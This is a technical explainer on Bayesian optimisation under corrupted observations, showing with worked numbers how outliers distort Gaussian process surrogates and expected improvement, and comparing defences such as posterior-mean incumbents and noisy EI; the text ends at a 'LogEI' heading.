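# Robust Bayesian optimisation with corrupted observations: how outliers mislead expected improvement and Thompson sampling, and which defences work

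## What is Bayesian optimisation, and what counts as a corrupted observation?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the input that maximises a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the evaluations so far and uses the model to choose which input to evaluate next. Engineers use it to design systems, chemists to choose experiments, and machine-learning researchers to tune their models' settings. It originated in work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the surge of interest within machine learning to a 2012 paper by Snoek and colleagues, who found the method useful for training neural networks.

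The function to maximise is called the objective, f. According to Frazier, it typically has no more than about 20 inputs, no available derivatives, and no known shape, such as concavity, that would let a simpler method work. It can usually be evaluated a few hundred times at most, and sometimes far fewer. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that a single experiment in materials research takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

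With so little data, each value matters a lot. The standard method assumes that each value equals f plus a little random noise, and a corrupted observation violates that assumption.

### The loop

Neiswanger, Kandasamy and colleagues (2019), for example, tuned a neural network on a diabetes dataset in *ProBO*. Each input x consisted of four numbers: the number of layers, their width, the learning rate and the batch size. The objective f(x) was the network's accuracy on validation data, which are not used in training. An optimiser handles such a problem in five steps.

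1. Train networks at a few settings spread across the allowed ranges. This is the initial design. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) passes on a recommendation from Jones and colleagues to start with several roughly evenly spread points, because the usual selection rule can be unreliable with very little data.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results: a statistical model that gives, for every possible setting, a predicted accuracy and an uncertainty about it.
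3. Score candidate settings with an acquisition function, a formula that turns prediction and uncertainty into one number. Scoring needs only the surrogate, so it costs almost nothing next to a training run. (Trust-region methods such as TuRBO score only candidates in a box around the best point so far.)
4. Train a network at the setting with the highest score and record its accuracy.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, report either the setting with the best recorded value or the one with the highest predicted mean.

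Bayesian optimisation keeps every recorded value until the end of the run. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, contrast this with gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms, which are naturally resilient to a bad value because they have a short memory.

### The surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function m(x) gives the value to expect at x before any data arrive, and is often just a constant. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), which determines how much a value at one input reveals about the value at another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

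k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance τ² sets how far f tends to deviate from its mean. The length-scale ℓ sets the distance over which values of f stay similar; the shorter it is, the faster f tends to change. Many implementations give each input its own length-scale, so that accuracy can vary sharply with the learning rate but hardly at all with the batch size. The Matérn kernel is also common and allows rougher functions.

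Recorded values carry noise. The standard model is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent normal errors with mean zero and a single noise variance σ² for all observations. Given n observations, f(x) at any input again has a normal distribution, the posterior, with mean and variance

μ(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here y lists the recorded values and m their prior means, K contains the kernel values between every pair of evaluated inputs, kₓ contains the kernel values between x and each evaluated input, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula adds a weighted sum of the differences y − m to the prior mean. The second subtracts the variance explained by the data from the prior variance.

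Suppose the prior mean accuracy is 0.70, the signal standard deviation τ is 0.10, the noise standard deviation σ is 0.02, and one training run has scored 0.80. At that run's setting, the posterior mean is 0.796 and the standard deviation is 0.02. One length-scale away, the mean is 0.758 and the standard deviation is 0.08. Three length-scales away, the run has almost no influence, so the mean returns to about 0.70 and the standard deviation to about 0.10. The recorded values appear only in the formula for the mean, and they enter it linearly, so a large enough error in one value can shift the mean by any amount.

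The constants τ², ℓ and σ² are hyperparameters, and somebody or something has to set them. The standard approach picks the values that maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log-probability of the recorded data under the model:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost any data. As alternatives, Frazier describes adding a prior that discourages unreasonable hyperparameters, or averaging predictions over many plausible ones. All three methods use the recorded values, so the same data determine both the shape of the model and its predictions.

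### Choosing the next input

Expected improvement (EI) is the most common acquisition function. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which one evaluation remains and the optimiser must then return the best point it has evaluated. Let f⁺ be the incumbent, the value that the optimiser treats as the best so far. Evaluating at x gains f(x) − f⁺ if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. EI is the average gain under the surrogate's prediction. Because the prediction is normal, the average has a closed form, which *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) states for maximisation:

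EI(x) = s(x) [φ(z) + z Φ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / s(x)

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Where s(x) is zero, EI is the larger of μ(x) − f⁺ and zero.

If the incumbent has an accuracy of 0.80, a candidate with a predicted accuracy of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an EI of 0.0008. A candidate with a lower prediction of 0.75 but a standard deviation of 0.10 has an EI of 0.020, over twenty times as much. EI is higher for the more uncertain candidate because it has more chance of a large improvement, and any result below the incumbent counts as zero improvement, however poor it is.

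The incumbent is the best recorded value when observations have no noise. Noise may make a value the best only by chance, and *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* notes that many versions of EI use the best posterior mean instead. This small implementation choice becomes important when observations are corrupted.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) scores a candidate by μ(x) + βs(x), where β sets the weight given to uncertainty. With β = 2, the two candidates above score 0.81 and 0.95, so UCB also picks the second. Thompson sampling (TS) draws one random function from the posterior and evaluates f where that function peaks. TS therefore chooses each input with the probability that the surrogate assigns to that input maximising f.

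Theorists measure the quality of a search by its regret. If x* is the true maximiser, the regret of evaluation t is f(x*) − f(xₜ), and the cumulative regret over T evaluations is

R_T = Σₜ [f(x*) − f(xₜ)]

A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that R_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per evaluation shrinks towards zero. The definition of regret uses the true f, not the recorded values, so recording a falsely high accuracy does not reduce regret.

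### Where corrupted values come from

A corrupted observation, or outlier, is a recorded value that comes from something other than f plus its ordinary noise. Training runs often produce outliers. In the tuning problem from *ProBO*, any run that had not converged after 60 seconds returned an accuracy of 30%, whatever the network might have reached with more time. Neiswanger and colleagues gave their optimiser a flag for runs that had timed out, without which the 30% would look like a measurement. A crash that returns nothing leaves a missing value, which becomes a corrupted observation only if software fills the gap with a placeholder. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues simulated less obvious failures, in which a network trained for 5 passes through its data instead of 20, or an input/output error left an image model with between 100 and 1,000 training images.

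Laboratory observations can also be corrupted. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) mention failed setups, contaminated petri dishes and malfunctioning sensors, and *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (2026) adds calibration errors and transmission noise. In physical experiments, people often enter results by hand and can mistype them. The tests in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (2026) come from signal processing, where isolated spikes contaminate the measurements used to tune beamformers and adaptive filters.

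It is harder to say how often corrupted observations occur in ordinary use. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues found that screening for outliers improved hyperparameter tuning even when they had injected none, and took this as a sign that short training and unlucky random initialisation had already produced some. This evidence is indirect, because screening can help even when the discarded values are correct. In their robot-walking test, it also helped by discarding real crashes that a single GP fitted badly.

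Errors in the input x, such as when an oven runs hotter than its dial shows, are a different problem, because the recorded value is a true value of f but at a different x from the one recorded. Ezzerg and colleagues treat the search for optima that remain good under such shifts as a separate line of research, and *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* describes it as complementary to protection against corrupted values.

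### False highs, false lows and values that look normal

A false high is an observation above the true value at its input, which suggests a peak that does not exist, while a false low is below the true value and can hide a good region. Training failures mostly produce false lows, since a network that stops early or trains on little data tends to score badly. False highs come from other kinds of mistakes, such as someone entering 87 where the scale runs from 0 to 1, or a script scoring a network on its own training data.

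Whether an outlier is a false high or a false low depends on whether the search maximises or minimises. Garnett, in *Bayesian Optimization*, calls that choice arbitrary, since negating the objective converts one into the other. Negation also swaps highs and lows. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues minimise, so the abnormally high values in their benchmarks count as false lows here.

The size of a corruption matters as well as its direction. An accuracy of 87 on a scale that ends at 1 is easy to catch. When Yu and colleagues assembled a database of more than 1,600 catalyst records, they removed outliers with an interquartile-range rule, which discards values far outside the middle half of the data. This rule ignores the input that produced each value. Suppose a truncated run records 0.71 at a setting where a full run would have reached 0.84. Many uncorrupted runs also score 0.71, so only a comparison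 with similar settings could expose the error. Similarly, in the robot-walking test of Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, a robot with a good gait trips over an insurmountable obstacle and receives a reward like that of a robot with a bad gait. Ament, Santorella and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Gaussian Processes via Relevance Pursuit*, stress that outliers in their sense may fall within the normal range of outputs.

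### Models of corruption

A defence, and still more a proof, needs an assumption about how corruption arises. Ament and colleagues describe sparse corruption with the model

y = Z f(x) + (1 − Z) W

where Z is 1 for a clean observation and 0 for a corrupted one, and W is whatever the faulty process returns. (Ordinary noise can join f(x) without changing the idea.) The probability p that Z is 0 is the contamination rate. Their example is a sensor that sometimes reports a random number from its range. If the range is 0 to 1, the true value 0.90 and p = 0.1, the recorded values average 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. Repeating the measurement and averaging will settle on 0.86, and never on 0.90.

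If the fault is equally likely everywhere and W does not depend on x, this average still peaks where f does, and the danger is that a few unlucky draws mislead the optimiser when data are scarce. Faults that depend on x are worse. If large networks time out more often than small ones, the average itself can peak in the wrong place, and repeating the evaluations will not help. Neiswanger and colleagues allow for such dependence, including contamination that is more frequent near the optimum.

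Huber contamination, introduced by Peter Huber in 1964, is more general. In the notation of *Bayesian Robustness* (2019), with p for the contamination rate, the data come from the mixture (1 − p)P + pQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution. Sparse corruption with independent faults is the special case in which Q is the distribution of W. For sequential decisions, *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) uses a stronger model, in which an adversary picks the returned value on each corrupted round after seeing the current choice and the whole history. The contamination rate must stay below one half. Proofs use an adversary because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible value also holds against a broken sensor.

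Heavy-tailed noise is a different assumption, though papers often discuss the two together. Every observation is f(x) plus an error from one distribution, such as the Student-t, that produces large deviations more often than the normal does. There is no separate faulty process, and the errors centre on zero, so the median of repeated measurements approaches f(x). Ament and colleagues associate such noise with finance, geophysics and epidemiology. It is a poor model of a timeout that always returns 30%, because those errors generally don't centre on zero.

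The last two models limit the corruption directly and make no assumptions about its probability. Both write the observation at step t as yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ + cₜ, where cₜ is the corruption. One line of work caps the total size of the corruption, requiring Σ|cₜ| ≤ C for some constant C. Ezzerg and colleagues object that a single large enough error uses up any such allowance, so they cap the number of corrupted observations instead and let each cₜ be arbitrarily large, even infinite. Research on bandits, where the learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, changed similarly. According to *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019), some of the first papers on corrupted bandits assumed bounded rewards and a cap on cumulative contamination. The 2019 paper allows unbounded contamination.

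A cap on the number of corruptions and a cap on their total size can rank the same errors in opposite order. If a typist enters 87 instead of 0.87 for one of 100 training runs, the number of corruptions is 1 and their total size is 86.13. If a scoring bug instead adds 0.01 to every accuracy, the total size is only 1, but all 100 observations are corrupt. A guarantee under one cap may therefore be worthless under the other, and a cap on total size handles the typing error badly.

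## What does one wrong value do to the surrogate?

With the hyperparameters held fixed, a corrupted observation can shift a Gaussian process surrogate's posterior mean by an arbitrarily large amount without changing its posterior variance. When the optimiser refits the hyperparameters, the error can also distort the noise variance and length-scales, which changes predictions everywhere.

### The shift in the posterior mean

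Start with a surrogate fitted to clean data. At some input x_c it predicts a mean μ₋(x_c) with variance s₋²(x_c), and then a recorded value y_c arrives for that input. Ezzerg and colleagues write the new posterior mean at any input x as

μ(x) = μ₋(x) + W(x, x_c) [y_c − μ₋(x_c)]

W(x, x_c) = cov₋(x, x_c) / (s₋²(x_c) + σ²)

where cov₋ is the posterior covariance given the clean data. The square bracket holds the gap between the recorded value and its leave-one-out prediction, which is what the surrogate predicts for one observation from all the others. The weight W converts that gap into a change at x.

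If y_c = f(x_c) + ε + c, where c is an error, the error adds W(x, x_c) · c to the posterior mean at x. W depends on the inputs and hyperparameters but not on the recorded values, so it is the same for an error of 0.1 as for an error of 1,000. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the recorded values either, so the error doesn't change it.

The cause is the assumption of normal noise, which penalises residuals quadratically, as *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* points out. Take a single observation y = 5, with prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. The posterior mean at that input is the value of f that minimises

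f² / (2 × 1) + (5 − f)² / (2 × 0.01)

The penalty for attributing the whole 5 to noise is 1,250, because the error would be fifty noise standard deviations, compared with 12.5 for attributing it all to f. The total penalty is smallest at f = 4.95, so the model attributes 99% of the recorded value to the function. The model does not allow for any other explanation, such as a typing error.

### A worked example

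The shift and posterior standard deviation below show how far the damage spreads for the same numbers, with a squared-exponential kernel and the corrupted observation as the only data.

| Distance from the corrupted input | Shift in the posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99c | 0.10 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.60c | 0.80 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.13c | 0.99 |

Suppose the objective is 0 throughout this region and the recorded value is 5. At the corrupted input, the surrogate predicts 4.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the prediction is about fifty standard deviations too high. One length-scale away, the prediction is 3.0, which is almost four standard deviations too high. Two length-scales away, it is 0.67, which is within one standard deviation of the truth.

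Repeating the evaluation only partly corrects the error. If the second value at the same input is a correct 0, the posterior mean drops to 2.49, far from both values. The standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.07, as it would if the two values had agreed. A person who saw 0 and 5 from an instrument with a noise level of 0.1 would suspect a fault, but the variance formula does not take the difference between the values into account.

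Clean neighbours also reduce the shift, provided they are very close. With one clean observation on each side, the shift at the corrupted input is 0.97c when they are one length-scale away, 0.78c at half a length-scale and 0.42c at a quarter.

Neighbouring observations can also create a new error further out. In the half-length-scale case, a false high raises the mean by 0.78c at its own input but lowers it by 1.13c one length-scale away on either side. This happens because the squared-exponential kernel favours very smooth functions, and a smooth curve that rises to a narrow peak between two low points tends to keep falling beyond them. For the same reason, a false low can produce a false peak nearby.

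### The posterior influence function

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, measure this kind of damage with the posterior influence function (PIF). They take a dataset D, replace one recorded value y_m with a contaminated value y_m^c to obtain a dataset D^c, and compare the posteriors for the function values **f** at the evaluated inputs:

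PIF(y_m^c, D) = KL( p(**f** | D) ‖ p(**f** | D^c) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A posterior is robust in this sense if the PIF stays below some finite bound for every y_m^c.

The standard GP fails this test. The KL divergence between two normal distributions has terms that compare their covariances and a term that compares their means. Contamination does not change the covariance, so only the term for the means survives. Writing c for y_m^c − y_m, Altamirano and colleagues obtain

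PIF = ½ [(K + σ²I)⁻¹K]_mm c² / σ²

The matrix entry is the weight W of the observation at its own input. In the worked example it is 0.99, so the PIF is 49.5c². An error of 0.1, the size of ordinary noise, gives a PIF of about 0.5, while an error of 5 gives about 1,240. The two clean neighbours at half a length-scale reduce the constant from 49.5 to 39, but the PIF still grows quadratically with the error. A smaller noise variance increases the PIF because σ² is in the denominator. Surrogates that assume almost noiseless data, as is common for computer simulations, are therefore the most vulnerable to a wrong value.

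*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) uses an older definition of influence, the rate at which the posterior density changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a chosen point. In an example with 100 observations, influence grew without limit under the quadratic loss as the point moved away from the rest of the data. It levelled off under Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones.

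Several extensions of the standard GP have the same weakness:

- Some surrogates model several outputs jointly, such as a network's accuracy and its training time. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2025) shows that one contaminated value can then have unlimited influence on the other outputs too, as long as the model treats them as correlated.
- For large datasets, approximate GPs summarise the data to save computing time. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2025), in *Robust and Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, argue that such approximations can amplify the effect of outliers. They examine a version that widens its uncertainty to allow for approximation error, and find that its PIF is unbounded as well.
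- A noise level that varies with the input does not help by itself. Altamirano and colleagues show that a bound requires an observation's weight to fall as its recorded value becomes more extreme.

Robustness in this sense is a limited guarantee. A surrogate that ignored all its data would have a PIF of zero but be useless. The bound on the PIF may also be large, and it covers only one replaced value, with the inputs and hyperparameters fixed. The definition concerns what happens as errors become extreme, so it is little help in judging the effect of a truncated training run whose recorded accuracy is only slightly too low.

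### Refitted hyperparameters

In practice the optimiser usually refits the hyperparameters as data arrive, by maximising the log marginal likelihood. The contribution of a corrupted observation to that sum is the log-density of its value under its leave-one-out prediction:

−½ (y_c − μ₋)² / v − ½ log v − ½ log 2π, with v = s₋² + σ²

In the earlier example, the corrupted value of 5 has a clean value of 0 half a length-scale away on each side. There v is 0.046, so the first term is −269. Fitting the hyperparameters can remove most of this penalty by making the prediction at the corrupted input less certain. Raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 changes the term to −9. Cutting the length-scale to a quarter of its value instead changes it to −13, because the neighbours then carry little information about the corrupted input.

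Clean observations provide only weak evidence against such changes. A clean value that matches its prediction contributes only about 1.5 less to the log-likelihood when its predictive variance grows from 0.046 to nearly 1. It would take more than 150 such values to outweigh one error of this size, and many searches never run that many evaluations.

Raising the noise variance to 1 lowers the weight of a lone clean observation at its own input from 0.99 to 0.50 and raises the standard deviation there from 0.10 to 0.71. This gives some protection because the corrupted value loses weight too, but every correct evaluation then has less influence on the surrogate, however far it is from the error. Shortening the length-scale instead makes the surrogate fit a spike at the error and return quickly to the prior mean elsewhere, so good results give little information about nearby settings. *Statistical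 Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, warns that too flexible a length-scale makes a GP fit the noise. The determinant term in the marginal likelihood normally penalises this, but a large enough outlier outweighs the penalty. If each input has its own length-scale, the fit may shorten only one of them, making an input with no real effect appear to matter.

The surrogate is overconfident near the error when its hyperparameters are fixed, but refitting them may make it too uncertain everywhere. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues show an example in which a standard GP's predictions are both biased and highly uncertain.

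Altamirano and colleagues measured the combined effect on four regression datasets, corrupting 10% of the observations and refitting the hyperparameters. They tried clustered outliers, outliers shifted at random in both directions, and outliers shifted only downwards. The table gives the standard GP's mean absolute error on test data, averaged over 50 splits.

| Dataset | No outliers | Clustered | Both directions | Downwards only |
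|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Boston | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Energy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Yacht | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

One-sided errors did the most harm on all four datasets, probably because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This matters for tuning because failed training runs mostly give values that are too low. The results do not separate the effect of the shift in the mean from that of the damage to the hyperparameters. The datasets also have 300 to 768 observations, more than a typical search collects.

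### Standardised outputs

A similar problem can arise before the fit begins, because many implementations standardise the recorded values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Ezzerg and colleagues use BoTorch, a Bayesian optimisation library that standardises data by default, and found that standardising made their computations considerably more stable.

Standardisation hides the size of an outlier and compresses the clean values. Suppose 20 clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a 21st value is 100. Together they have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of about 21. After standardisation, the clean values have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the outlier is at 4.5. An outlier of one million would also be at 4.5, because no value among 21 can lie more than √20 standard deviations from their mean.

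With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 on the standardised scale, the surrogate now predicts 4.8 in the original units at unexplored inputs, with a standard deviation of 21. That mean is higher than any prediction from the clean data. The assumed noise has a standard deviation of 2.1, twice the spread of the clean values. Real differences between good and bad settings are negligible next to this uncertainty, so the acquisition function can barely use them.

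Google's optimisation service, Vizier, has partial protection. According to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), it subtracts the median, which one wrong value hardly moves, and divides by a root-mean-square deviation, which a false high can still inflate. It then rescales all values below the median to match the lower half of a normal distribution. After this step, a very low value is no longer extreme, but it still ranks as the worst result so far and can steer the search away from a good setting. The step doesn't change values above the median, so it doesn't protect against false highs.

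Finally, Vizier replaces the result of any infeasible trial with a value set half the range of the rescaled values below the worst of them. That makes sense if the setting cannot work, but if the trial failed by chance, the replacement is itself falsely low.

### Why later evaluations may not repair the damage

Bayesian optimisation never discards a recorded value, so an error enters every later decision, and new evaluations reduce its influence only if they are nearby. In the worked example, the weight at the corrupted input would still be 0.99 after a hundred clean evaluations five length-scales away.

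A method that forgets old data limits how long an error lasts, but not how much harm it does at first. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves that the linear-Gaussian update, the basis of the Kalman filter for tracking changing quantities, also has an unbounded PIF. Ezzerg and colleagues point out that even if the weight of a corrupted observation shrinks as the search goes on, an adversary can choose an error large enough to compensate. That argument requires errors of unlimited size, which a faulty sensor with a fixed range cannot produce. Enough nearby evaluations will eventually outweigh the errors it does produce.

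An optimiser rarely spreads its evaluations evenly, and acquisition functions such as EI and UCB favour inputs where the surrogate is uncertain. An evaluation's weight in the surrogate's prediction at that input is s₋² / (s₋² + σ²), which is close to 1 where the surrogate was uncertain beforehand. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weight is 0.50 where the standard deviation was 0.1 and 0.90 where it was 0.3. Errors therefore tend to occur where there are few nearby evaluations to correct them. A falsely low value may then discourage further evaluations nearby, because the surrogate predicts poor values there with little uncertainty. A falsely high value is more likely to attract evaluations that correct it.

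*Speeding up high-throughput characterization of materials libraries by active learning* (2023) tested sequential search in the laboratory, using a GP to choose where to measure electrical resistance next on ten materials libraries, samples that each contain many compositions. To imitate short-circuited measuring pins, the researchers added random errors of 0.8 to 1.2 megaohms at three measurement areas. The standard GP stopped predicting the resistance correctly as soon as one of these areas was measured. A second GP, which also received the variance of each measurement, continued to predict it correctly. Without the added errors, the two GPs performed about equally well.

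The researchers had to switch off output standardisation to use the second GP, so part of its advantage may come from that change. It also relied on information about how reliable a value was, which many searches lack because a single training run returns only an accuracy.

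## How do outliers mislead expected improvement?

Expected improvement (EI) compares the surrogate's prediction at a candidate with the incumbent, and a corrupted observation can distort both. It shifts the posterior mean, so different inputs look promising. If it is also the highest value recorded, many implementations adopt it as the incumbent, and EI then measures improvement over a value that the objective may never reach.

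How much an outlier distorts the incumbent depends on how the software defines the incumbent. In *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023) say that EI with the best recorded value is arguably the most widely used acquisition function and is the default in many packages. The examples below start with this version. They use the surrogate from the previous section, with prior mean 0, signal variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and fixed hyperparameters. One correct evaluation has recorded a value of 1, which is the incumbent.

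### A false high

A setting far from that evaluation has a true value of 0.2, but someone records it as 3. The table gives EI at several candidates, first with the correct value and then with the error.

| Candidate | 0.2 recorded correctly | 0.2 recorded as 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplored input (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.083 | 0.0004 |
| Best candidate near the correct value of 1 | 0.16 | 0.0007 |
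| 0.4 length-scales from the setting | 0.003 | 0.061 |
| 1 length-scale from the setting | 0.054 | 0.023 |

With correct data, the best candidate near the known good value has about twice the expected improvement (EI) of an unexplored input, so the search balances the two. After the error, a candidate beside the false peak has about 160 times the EI of an unexplored input, so the next evaluation goes there.

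If the objective is about 0.2 throughout this neighbourhood, that evaluation returns 0.2. A smooth function that falls from 3 to 0.2 within 0.4 length-scales must be steep, so the surrogate extends the slope to the other side of the false peak and now predicts 4.9 at a point 0.7 length-scales away on that side. The next evaluation goes there and also returns 0.2. EI around the false peak then falls to about 0.000002, below its value at unexplored inputs, and the search moves on. The error has wasted two evaluations with one input, and the detour is likely to be longer with more inputs because there are more directions to check.

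### Why the incumbent stays too high

The search has left the false peak, but the incumbent is still 3. The incumbent is the maximum of all observed values, so no number of correct evaluations can lower it. Even re-evaluating the corrupted setting and getting 0.2 leaves the incumbent at 3.

An inflated incumbent makes the optimiser stop refining good settings and evaluate wherever the surrogate is most uncertain. For example, a candidate with a predicted value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would probably improve on the correct best value of 1. With an incumbent of 1, its EI is 0.245, about three times that of an unexplored input. If an outlier raises the incumbent to 3, the candidate's EI falls to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the unexplored input's EI is about eight million times higher.

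Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, explain this drift through the derivatives of EI. In the notation used here, the derivative is Φ(z) with respect to the predicted mean and φ(z) with respect to the standard deviation. The ratio Φ(z)/φ(z) measures how much EI weights a higher predicted mean relative to greater uncertainty. If the incumbent exceeds the true maximum by any fixed amount, even 0.01, z at the chosen inputs tends to minus infinity as the surrogate becomes more certain, and the ratio tends to zero. A ratio of zero means pure exploration, for which cumulative regret grows linearly. Wang and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that EI with this incumbent can fail to have sublinear regret for this reason.

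Further tests covered six standard functions, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with 100 runs of 500 evaluations after the initial design. With a noise standard deviation of 0.001, using the best recorded value as the incumbent worked about as well as using incumbents based on the posterior mean. At higher noise levels it did noticeably worse, especially on the harder functions. On a four-input function with a noise level of 0.1, the best recorded value typically exceeded the true maximum within the 40 initial evaluations. The noise in these tests was normally distributed. A large, falsely high observation causes the same failure immediately, with a much bigger gap between the best recorded value and the true maximum.

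Existing theory gives little reassurance that EI can handle outliers. Wang and colleagues prove that, under normal noise, EI with the best recorded value achieves either sublinear cumulative regret or a rapidly shrinking upper bound on the gap between the true maximum and the best recorded value. A single falsely high observation can make that gap negative even if the search has found nothing good.

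*Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) notes that on many problems EI gives too little signal once the search has found a large enough value, even if that value is genuine. A falsely high observation can cause the same problem on the first evaluation.

### A false low

Now suppose the corrupted setting has a true value of 2, near the optimum, but is recorded as −3. One length-scale away, the surrogate predicts −1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.80. EI there is 0.00004, compared with 0.083 at an unexplored input. If the 2 had been recorded correctly, it would have become the incumbent, and EI would have been 0.066 at the nearby input and 0.008 at the unexplored one. The error therefore reduces the nearby input's EI from about eight times that of an unexplored input to about 1/1,900 of it.

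EI stays below half its value at an unexplored input until 2.1 length-scales from the false low. In a one-dimensional problem, a single error therefore suppresses the search across an interval about four length-scales wide. The suppression gets stronger as the search finds better values elsewhere. If the incumbent rises from 1 to 1.5, EI falls by a factor of about three at an unexplored input, but by a factor of about 15 at the candidate beside the false low.

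Martinez-Cantin, McCourt and Tee (2017), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood*, describe the same trap for an outlier near the optimum. The incumbent matters less here than it does with a falsely high observation. It stays at 1 when it should be 2, which inflates EI elsewhere, but any later correct value above 1 will raise it.

### Using the posterior mean as the incumbent

The simplest alternative replaces the best recorded value with the best posterior mean. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, take the maximum of the posterior mean over all inputs, while *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* takes it over the evaluated inputs only. Wang and colleagues prove sublinear cumulative regret for both under normal noise. They recommend using only the evaluated inputs in most cases, because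 maximising over all inputs requires an extra global optimisation at every step.

Neither version helps immediately after the false high, because the surrogate attributes 99% of the recorded value of 3 to the function, so the incumbent falls only to 2.97. They help later, because correct evaluations can lower the posterior mean.

Using the highest posterior mean as the incumbent also makes the search return to the false peak. At the input with that mean, z is zero and EI equals s(x)φ(0), or about 0.4 standard deviations. After the two correct evaluations beside the false high, the highest predicted value is 2.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so EI there is 0.04, compared with 0.000002 when the incumbent is the best recorded value. One more correct evaluation at that input would lower its predicted value from 2.62 to 1.41.

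Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) found in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* that, under ordinary noise, EI measured against the posterior mean often clusters its candidates and explores too little. But when an observation is falsely high, some clustering is useful because it exposes the error.

An incumbent can also err in the other direction. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) proposes an optimistic estimate of the best value so far, which makes EI more conservative. After a false high, this estimate would raise the threshold even further.

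### Noisy EI

A posterior mean is a single number, although the true value at each evaluated input is uncertain. Noisy EI, which Letham and colleagues developed for randomised experiments at Facebook, averages over that uncertainty:

NEI(x) = ∫ EI(x | **f**) p(**f** | D) d**f**

Here **f** lists the unknown true values at the evaluated inputs, and D is the recorded data. The integral has no closed form, so the software approximates it in four steps:

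1. Draw a plausible set of true values at the evaluated inputs from the posterior.
2. Fit a GP to those values as if they had no noise, keeping the same hyperparameters.
3. Compute ordinary EI from that GP, with the highest drawn value as the incumbent.
4. Repeat for many draws and average the results.

Constraints, such as a limit on memory use, enter in the same way, through draws of their true values.

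The next table shows the EI that each of the three definitions gives an unexplored input. The right-hand column shows the EI after three re-evaluations of the corrupted setting, each returning 0.2.

| Incumbent | Just after the false high | After three correct re-evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded value | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Best posterior mean | 0.0004 | 0.085 |
| Drawn true values (noisy EI) | 0.0004 | 0.084 |

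Noisy EI gives almost no protection until the surrogate recovers from the outlier, because it averages over draws from that surrogate. Nearly all the draws are between 2.8 and 3.2 at the corrupted setting, so the average includes almost no scenario in which the recorded value is wrong.

Noisy EI would not lead to those three re-evaluations, because it is zero at every evaluated input and so never repeats a setting exactly. Letham and colleagues point out that nearby evaluations can reduce the uncertainty instead, which works if the objective is smooth. An exact repeat would still be the clearest test of a suspicious value.

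In one set of simulations, noisy EI did better than EI with a posterior-mean incumbent on all four test problems, over 100 runs of 50 evaluations each. The noise was normal, and every method received the true noise variance. A typing error meets neither condition, so the results do not show how noisy EI performs on corrupted observations.

Changing the incumbent barely helps with a false low, because the outlier still distorts the predicted mean. In the earlier example, EI one length-scale from the corrupted setting is still only about 0.00005 with either alternative incumbent.

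### LogEI

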